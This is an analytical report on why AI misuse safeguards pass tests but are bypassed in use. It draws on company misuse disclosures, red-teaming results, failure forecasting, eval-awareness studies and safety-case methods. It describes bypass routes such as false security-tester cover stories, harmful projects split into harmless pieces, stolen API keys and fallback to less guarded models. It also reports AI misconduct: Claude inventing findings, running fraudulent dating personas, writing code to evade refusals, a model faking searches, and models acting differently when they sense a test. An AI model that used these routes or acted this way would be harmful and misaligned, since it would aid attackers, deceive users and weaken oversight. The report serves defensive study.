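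Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes investigations that began in different ways. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. One biology investigation began when a classifier blocked a request.

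Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that organisations hire after a security breach. These investigations start with the victim, so they can uncover attacks that an AI company's own monitoring missed.

Companies publish only some of the misuse they find. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical misuse. Its statistical work is also selective. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number of bans because they had enough recorded detail to classify.

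### Five routes around the safeguards

There are about three dozen cases in Anthropic's September set, not counting campaigns to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. Anthropic gives enough detail on roughly half to tell how the users got what they wanted. The table sorts those by route, and one case can appear in several rows.

| Route | Cases | Safeguard it gets around |
|---|---|---|
| A false or cleaned-up account of the purpose | 6 | The model's refusals |
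| A harmful project split into harmless-looking pieces | 6 | Refusals and classifiers that judge one request or session |
| Stolen or resold access | 6 | Account bans, identity checks and regional blocks |
| A move to a less guarded model | 2 | The better-protected model's classifiers |
| Requests the safeguards did not cover | 4 | None, because the system let the request through |

Most of the users in these cases needed only a plausible story, patience or someone else's account to get around the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't describe a universal jailbreak in any of the cases.

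### Attackers who posed as security testers

The two best-known cases from 2025 both relied on a false claim of legitimate purpose. In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

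The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. This simple jailbreak worked because the model had no way to check the story. Anthropic's automated monitoring apparently missed the operation too, since investigators found it through ad hoc searches for misuse. The company then began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

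A much better-resourced group used a similar story to bypass safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

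The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. These methods got past Claude's refusals, but monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

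Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If that left the operators with 10% to 20%, the same staff could in principle have run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. They also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Claude therefore mainly made the attacks faster and less labour-intensive, and there is little sign that it provided techniques the group lacked.

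Google has also encountered false claims of this kind. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag contests, which are legal hacking competitions.

### Projects split into pieces

In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an Iranian user was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards stopped the work less consistently when the user split it into ordinary web-development tasks across smaller sessions. The resulting tools could record keystrokes and extract saved passwords. A test that used only the openly malicious requests would have measured the 90% refusal rate without showing how the safeguards handled the rest of the project.

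A group in northern Yemen used Claude to work on guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

Claude took the place of software engineers in that project, but the group already had the hardware and relevant expertise. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work. The ban did not remove all the benefit, because the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

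Some harmful projects consist of routine tasks from the start. A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents, which together formed a scheme to get around European trade controls. Claude also helped the manager write briefings that stated this aim openly, so the harmless appearance of the other requests can't fully explain why the safeguards failed.

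### Stolen and resold access

In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. During the month-long campaign, the hacktivist accessed Claude with stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to connect to it. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

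A stolen key defeats the safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. It doesn't make Claude comply with a harmful request, so the hacktivist must also have got past the model's refusals and any classifiers, or made requests that they allowed. Anthropic doesn't say which, but it reports that Claude helped develop and debug a method of breaking into websites, which seems well within what cyber safeguards should cover.

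Criminals also steal keys in the course of other crimes. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, took one victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the work, which looked like legitimate business because it came from the victim's account. A steady supply of stolen keys also makes losing any one account less of a setback.

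Resellers offer easier access to Claude. A Chinese app studio used them to run a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few sampled cases, Claude noted in its reasoning the harm to a user who had disclosed serious illness or distress, but it stayed in character.

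### Moving to a less guarded model

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

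The classifier worked as intended, but the scientists could still seek the same help elsewhere. The operator regained access within days of Anthropic banning the accounts. Claude then wrote much of the code for routing biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer described the work as a fix for excessive refusals.

Another researcher, planning experiments on bird flu in mammals, used two of Anthropic's weaker models for weeks because the classifiers on stronger ones robustly block this subject. The safeguards did not stop the research, but Anthropic judges that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study design.

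Only one of the September cases involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity to train their own model, a practice called distillation. Fable's safeguards disrupted the attempt enough that they gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

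Zhipu's retreat is good evidence that Fable's classifiers can frustrate a determined organisation outside a test. The lack of other Fable cases is less informative, because the model was publicly available for only about two of the nine months Anthropic covered.

OpenAI has also found users combining models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a suspected Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each company then sees only the part done with its own model, which may look harmless.

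### Requests the safeguards never covered

Sometimes a user doesn't need to bypass the safeguards. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the research was dual use and focused on weakening the virus. Two other researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, again with little interference. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds, mostly with a stated medical purpose.

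Two units linked to Iran's security services used 16 Claude accounts to build tools for identifying and monitoring Iranians. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it often helped with the software that did the profiling. Anthropic's rules prohibit such surveillance, so the safeguards covered less than the rules did.

### How much the help mattered

Anthropic's investigators define uplift as the gain in speed, scale and depth over doing the same work without AI. This definition gives a higher estimate of uplift than a comparison with other available tools, which could include a competitor's model or one the attacker runs privately. For example, a surveillance platform that a consultant built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

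The strongest 2026 evidence of uplift comes from cyberattacks. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It targeted about 50 organisations, although its hands-on break-ins were all in China.

A Russian espionage group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Whenever security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got past Claude's safeguards, so this case is among the least useful for repairing them, although it is one of the most serious the company has reported. In July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own account of one of the group's methods,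 which involved hotel Wi-Fi. That account gives some outside support for Anthropic's description of the attacks, but not for what it says about Claude's role.

Google reported in May 2026 that it had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Such an exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks that finding it may have prevented this. Google usually reports less dramatic misuse. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

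The influence operations that OpenAI reports seem to have gained less. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate effort to promote a supposed think tank, which apparently reached only small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that much of the Russian operation's published research came from people it had hired, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operation used ChatGPT to help with forged leaks and other tasks, but still depended on human labour.

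### Why cases don't give a failure rate

The published cases include only misuse that the companies detected, and the companies don't report the total number of attempts. Outsiders can't tell how many people asked for similar help and gave up after a refusal, so they can't calculate a success rate for attacks on the safeguards from these cases. The hacktivist's 14 break-ins among 42 targets reflect how well the victims protected themselves, and are almost no help in estimating how often Claude refused.

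Anthropic's biology investigation came closest to a systematic count. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The search could include only activity that Anthropic was able to link to those institutions.

Some misuse leaves little evidence for investigators. The platform for life scientists sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of conversations. Investigators found the platform because a request went outside that service and triggered a classifier. A more careful operator might never have appeared in the September cases.

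Better detection can also make misuse appear to worsen. Guru and colleagues scored each banned account for risk, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, an increase they acknowledge may be partly due to improved detection. Suppose 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and the company catches 80% of the careless and 20% of the careful. It bans 720 careless attackers and 20 careful ones, so careful attackers make up 2.7% of the bans. If it learns to catch 60% of the careful ones, their share rises to 7.7%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

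OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers mainly scams and influence operations, while Anthropic's September cases also include computer break-ins, weapons and biology. The difference may reflect who uses each company's models, what each company looks for, or what each decided to publish.

Banning accounts also does not necessarily stop an attack. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Every relevant safeguard worked, but outside researchers attribute more than 140 victims to the wider campaign.

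### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also fail people who aren't trying to misuse the model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that over months of conversation, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that no safeguard ended the conversations.

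OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT directed the user to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its protections. Some of the exchanges would then count as bypasses under a broad definition, but a safeguard meant to protect a user in crisis has to work even when that user tries to get around it.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post titled *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

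OpenAI described a decline in which replies become more likely to be unsafe as a conversation goes on. Long conversations would produce more failures even without this decline, because they contain more replies. To measure the decline, a tester would need to make the same request early in some conversations and late in others, and compare the answers.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. In October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was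 about 1.2 million people, so a failure affecting one in a thousand of them would reach 1,200 people a week.

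## Why safeguards that pass tests are bypassed in use

Tests and records of real use count different things, so the same safeguard can look strong in one and weak in another.

| Evidence | What it counts | Typical finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experiments | Listed requests that get an answer a judge grades as harmful | Adaptive searches succeed far more often than fixed disguises | Account bans, and whether the answers would help anyone |
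| Developers' tests | Attacks that get past a chosen set of safeguards | Newer models resist known attacks much better | Attacks that nobody at the company thought of |
| Expert red-teaming | Hours needed to find a bypass | Experts usually succeed, but need longer than they used to | How attackers with less skill or information would do |
| Public bypass reports | Successes that someone chose to announce | Narrow bypasses appear within days of a release | Failed attempts, and bypasses kept secret |
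| Records of real use | Misuse that a company detected and chose to describe | Attackers rely on cover stories, split-up projects and stolen accounts | Misuse that nobody detected |

These differences explain part of the disagreement. The rest has several causes, and the simplest is that a released model gets far more requests than a test contains.

### Small failure rates and large numbers

Suppose a safeguard detects 99% of harmful requests. A tester who sends 100 of them should expect one miss, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If users send one million harmful requests, the same safeguard misses 10,000:

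missed requests = harmful requests × (1 − detection rate)

The safeguard's detection rate is the same in use as it was in the test. Raising that rate to 99.9% would still leave 1,000 misses in a million attempts.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn a test result into an expected number of incidents. Broader definitions of failure, which can count gibberish, change both the totals and how models compare.

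The number of misses is also a poor guide to the number of successful attacks. The 10,000 misses could come from 10,000 people who each got one useless answer, or from 100 people who each found a reliable wording and used it 100 times. The second case is much more dangerous, and jailbreaks make it more likely because people reuse wordings that work.

A small test can miss a failure rate that matters at the scale of deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in a 520-prompt test. A clean result on 520 independent prompts rules out failure rates above about 0.57% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. Small tests are much better at finding common failures, since 299 prompts have a 95% chance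 of exposing a 1% failure rate.

Repeating one request can also reveal rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once, and to 74% at least once when each was sampled 10,000 times. Some of that rise may be judge error, because each extra response is another chance to mislabel a safe answer as harmful. A large population of users might together ask the same question 10,000 times, even though few individuals would.

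The larger number of requests in use can't fully explain why safeguards that pass tests are bypassed. If it did, safeguards would miss the same share of harmful requests in use as in tests, and bypasses would appear only after a great many attempts. But Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days by changing their request.

### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can't send a billion test requests before each release, but a smaller test can give clues about what a billion would reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start by estimating each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it will be harmful. A request that the model refuses in a test may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer.

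The riskiest request in a large sample will usually be riskier than the riskiest in a small one, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Jones and colleagues found that the increase tends to follow a regular pattern:

log(1 / Q(n)) ≈ c × n^(−k)

Only one request in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). The constants c and k are fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

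In a hypothetical example, Q is one in 10,000 for n = 100 and one in 1,000 for n = 1,000. The base-10 logarithm on the left falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. It should therefore fall to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A developer whose model refused all 1,000 test requests could then expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to get past the safeguards about once in 50 tries.

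Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to generate 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of their forecasts of the riskiest request were also within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

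With a factor-of-ten margin of error, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release, but not to choose between two similar models.

The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. Jailbreaks tend to violate these assumptions. An attacker who invents a new technique sends requests that the test sample did not represent, so the fitted curve may not apply to them.

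In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than grading thousands of full responses. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they searched full responses for key terms. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, so a forecast for billions of requests would extrapolate well beyond what they tested.

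### Listed tasks and ambiguous work

Test designers usually start with a list of tasks that a safeguard should block and give each task a clear goal, but users often bring work whose purpose is unclear. In high-risk security work, Anthropic separates legitimate requests from harmful ones by context, asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A test's author answers that question in advance by labelling the task harmful, while a classifier in a released product has to estimate the answer.

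Test prompts also look different from ordinary requests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was about 0.18 among prompts from the same set and about 0.06 between those prompts and the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

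Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI's records and had a newer model write the next response. They used these responses to forecast how often the model would produce prohibited content after release, and compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

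This is strong evidence that results on difficult prompts poorly predict behavior in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, who probably account for very little of the traffic. The study also excluded business accounts and the API. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that very rare failures also remain a problem. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

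Two other gaps in test coverage could matter for misuse. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the harms that red-teaming misses are concentrated in languages other than English and in non-Western settings. CyberScoop's podcast with Gray Swan chief executive Matt Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, discusses models that refuse harmful requests in text but comply when they have tools. Tests of written answers alone would miss those failures.

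If poor coverage were the main cause, safeguards should hold up well on tasks the developer had listed. Fable 5 partly fits this prediction, since its classifiers flagged 99.3% of undisguised attempts to develop exploits but missed some of Amazon's more ambiguous work. GPT-5.5 does not, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied.

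### Purposes that one conversation doesn't reveal

A filter that reads one conversation can use only the information in that conversation. Suppose attackers send ten requests to explain the code of a login system, and legitimate programmers send 10,000 identical ones. Even a better classifier could not tell the two groups apart, so it would have to block all 10,010 requests or allow them all.

Linking an account's requests gives more evidence of whether it belongs to an attacker than judging each request alone. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to send each of six kinds of request. If an account sends one of these, the chance that it belongs to an attacker rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If it sends all six, and each is independent evidence, the chance rises to 42%. If an attacker spreads the six requests over six unconnected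 accounts, or six companies' models, each account looks no more suspicious than any other that sent only one.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) describes how someone can combine permissible answers into an impermissible whole. This happened in several of the cases Anthropic investigated, including the rocket project in northern Yemen. The evidence is unusually direct because investigators could read the separate sessions and work out how they fitted together.

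Users don't always need to split a project to get help with it, however. The Russian procurement manager openly stated the aim of evading trade controls and still got help. A fair test would give the safeguards the same projects whole and in pieces. If they stopped both versions equally often, their narrow view of each project would not explain the failures. The closest comparison is the Iranian surveillance case, in which Claude refused 90% of openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user divided the work.

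### Systems and attackers that change after the test

A test result applies to one configuration, and the released product may use a different one. OpenAI says the results in GPT-5.5's system card come from an offline setting unless it states otherwise. AISI could not check that model's final safeguards because of a configuration problem, as The Decoder also reported.

Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to measure a model's underlying ability. OpenAI reports that AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers for this purpose in a July 2026 evaluation. The model's behavior in that evaluation is not evidence of a bypass, because the classifiers were not running.

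A small difference between the tested and deployed systems can let through more harmful requests than the failure rate measured in the test would suggest. Suppose a safeguard catches 99% of harmful requests, but a configuration error turns it off in one app that handles 10% of them. The system then misses 10.9% of harmful requests, or 109,000 per million, instead of the 10,000 expected from the test.

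Williams and colleagues found a mismatch between testing and use, although it concerned deception rather than misuse. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. After release the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product. Rates of various kinds of misbehaviour also often changed more while a model was in service than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the model's instructions.

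Attackers also improve. Davies said in 2025 that whenever defenders make progress, his AISI team develops more sophisticated attacks, and that he expected this to continue. Developers can tell these explanations apart by rerunning the original test on the released product. If the product now fails, it has changed, but if it still passes, the bypass must come from a new attack or from something the test never covered.

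### Models that recognise a test

A model might refuse more often when it recognises that someone is testing it, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. Most of the evidence about whether this happens with misuse requests comes from open-weight models, because researchers can read and alter their reasoning.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B each of 55 harmful requests 500 times. The model refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning stated that the user was testing its safety, compared with 34.7% when its reasoning did not mention a test. Suspicion of a test may not explain the whole gap, because a more blatant request could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Even on these 55 requests, which the researchers chose because they led to the most remarks about testing, the overall refusal rate was 44.7%,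 so removing the effect entirely would have lowered it by only about ten percentage points.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studies another open-weight model, QwQ-32B. It identifies 5,000 neurons, the model's small computing units, whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks and also reduced refusals. However, the loss of these remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. An experiment that suppresses awareness of tests can therefore weaken refusals directly and make that awareness seem more important than it was.

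Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which stated awareness of evaluation had a limited effect on open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may comply more readily if it believes nothing real is at stake. In a version of their study titled *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), changing the model's test awareness did not significantly change its compliance on HarmBench.

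Models' ability to recognize tests is probably a minor cause of jailbreaks. A real attacker's strange prompt may look as much like a test as a researcher's does, and a separate classifier would not be directly affected by whether the main model recognizes a test. Researchers could get stronger evidence by placing identical attacks in realistic and obviously artificial conversations with a commercial model. A large difference in refusals would show that test recognition matters more than it now appears to.

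### Contradictions that depend on definitions

Some bypasses are consistent with the test results. Amazon's narrow bypass, for example, was compatible with the claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic also thought people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

Anthropic also limited the claim to a date. It repeated the claim on June 30 with the words "at the time of writing", so a discovery in July would not make it false. To contradict it, someone would have to show that a tester had found, by that date, one technique that unblocked a wide range of harmful cyber tasks.

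Definitions can't explain every conflict, since AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were universal.

### Theoretical limits

Some theoretical work suggests that perfect safeguards are impossible under certain assumptions. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely, some prompt can still trigger it, and that the chance of triggering it increases with the prompt's length.

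The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and assumes that a prompt can gradually shift the balance between them. Suppose the odds of bad behaviour start at one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt doubles them. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to one. The result applies to the model alone, so a developer can still limit the length of prompts or add a classifier.

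*LLM Censorship* argues that no filter can correctly judge every output by its meaning if the model can follow instructions to express an answer in any form, including as a computer program. This is similar to a result in computer science that no general method can work out what every possible program will do. In practice, a developer can avoid the problem by blocking any output that the filter can't interpret, but this produces more false positives.

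*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that check only a model's inputs and outputs. If some cryptographic problems take a great deal of computation to solve, as the paper assumes, a harmful request could be disguised so that a powerful model can interpret it but a filter that uses less computation can't distinguish it from a harmless one. Codes that a model can decode but its classifier can't are a milder version of this problem.

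Anthropic's probes partly avoid that assumption because they read the model's internal activations, so this result leaves open whether they are secure.

### Why impossibility doesn't settle the cost

The theoretical results show that a bypass exists, but not how much work an attacker would need to find it. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a thief who tries one combination a second needs at most 17 minutes to open a three-digit lock and might need more than 11 days to open a six-digit one.

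The UK AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every language model system it had tested by late 2025, but one system took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as another.

By FAR.AI's estimates, someone who expected to make $5,000 from a crime might pay the $300 or less needed to break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not the $14,000 or more for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

A single jailbreak can work for everyone who uses the same model. If 1,000 people shared the cost of a $14,000 jailbreak, each would pay $14.

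### Systems that experts break without known misuse

Testing can also reveal bypasses that do not appear in reported misuse. AISI's experts have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, but none of Anthropic's published misuse cases from 2026 involves a universal jailbreak or a completed biological weapon. In June, Anthropic also said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to harm. Attackers have used other Claude models in serious cyberattacks, but they mostly got around the safeguards in simpler ways.

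One explanation is deterrence, since finding a jailbreak takes time and attackers may lose an account with each failed attempt. The best evidence for this is that staff at Zhipu gave up on collecting Fable's cybersecurity answers, although they moved to less guarded models instead of stopping. If deterrence were the main explanation, serious misuse should be much more common with poorly protected models. AISI broke an open-weight model's safeguards in 20 minutes, yet no publicly known biological attack has depended on such a model. The comparison is imperfect because open-weight models are often less capable.

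Lack of demand is a stronger explanation for biology. Many people try to get around refusals, but mostly out of curiosity, for fun or to get a particular answer. Very few people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and those who do also need materials, equipment and practical skill. In cybersecurity, demand for harmful help is clearly high, but criminals have little reason to develop a universal jailbreak if a cover story or a stolen key is enough.

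Serious misuse may also have happened undetected. Suppose ten groups make a serious attempt in a year, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success has a 30% chance of being discovered. On average, one attempt will succeed, but there is a 74% chance that investigators discover no successes. When attempts are few and detection is poor, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

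Misuse is more likely to go undetected for some harms than for others. A large biological attack would be hard to miss, even if nobody found the conversations that helped prepare it. A company might never learn that it had been hacked, let alone that the intruder had used a language model. Low demand and practical obstacles therefore probably explain most of the gap in biology, while undetected misuse is a much more plausible explanation in cybersecurity.

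If few capable people have tried to misuse a system, its clean record is weak evidence that its safeguards would stop a capable group that did try. This matters because demand for misuse can rise quickly.

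## Monitoring, repair and the estimate of remaining risk

A working jailbreak may still not get an attacker what they want, because the developer might notice the harmful exchanges and close the account or repair the weakness before the attacker has finished. Suppose two systems each take an expert seven hours to break. If one developer repairs the weakness the next day and the other takes six months, the second system is much more dangerous.

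A developer has to find a bypass before it can respond. Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable 5 traffic, partly to find bypasses, and acknowledges that this causes real problems with customers. SC Media quoted a warning that organisations in regulated industries should check whether the retention policy fits their legal obligations before using these models for sensitive work.

Thirty days of records are enough to reconstruct a short attack, but if a project runs for 90 days and no one notices it until the end, the records of the first 60 days may be gone.

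A repair can stop people whom monitoring has missed, which a ban can't, provided it covers the version of the jailbreak they are using. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much of a class of attack a developer can block after seeing one example of it. A language model wrote many variations of each example, and the researchers trained a classifier on them. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 for less similar attacks. If an attack had worked 48% of the time, those reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.2%.

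A repair can block attacks well beyond the reported example, but it protects less well as attacks differ more from that example. The researchers chose the attack strategies in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the repaired classifier could succeed more often.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case has to account for both how strong the safeguards are and what happens after they fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability case is an argument that the model can't give dangerous help, and a control case is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low even though it can.

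*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. It covers only novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get the answers, in any order, while the developer records how many each red-teamer has obtained over time. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's and 0 if it is no help. The resulting curve shows how the time needed grows with each further answer, which is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak.

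The developer simulates bans, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time for each one. The penalty is the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which a second team measures. If a red-teamer spends 30 hours getting 20 answers and would have lost four accounts, and each new account takes 10 hours, the total time is 70 hours.

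The next step converts time into harm:

yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards make each level of success take longer to reach:

p_protected(working time + evasion time) = p_unprotected(working time)

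Suppose ten people make an attempt each year, and anyone who persists long enough has a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 12 months | 2% | 0.01 |
| Model without safeguards | 3 months | 40% | 0.20 |
| Model with safeguards | 6 months | 10% | 0.05 |

The model adds 0.19 successes a year without safeguards and 0.04 with them, so the safeguards remove almost 80% of the added risk. If each success caused $100 million of damage, the model would still add an average of $4 million of damage a year. But if 30% of attackers would persist for six months, the same safeguards would remove only about a quarter of the added risk. The red team can measure the extra time, but the developer has to rely on experts to judge how patient attackers are.

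Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices still have to finish long projects. A developer that could always repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would have time to do so before the limit is passed. The one-month period is arbitrary, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

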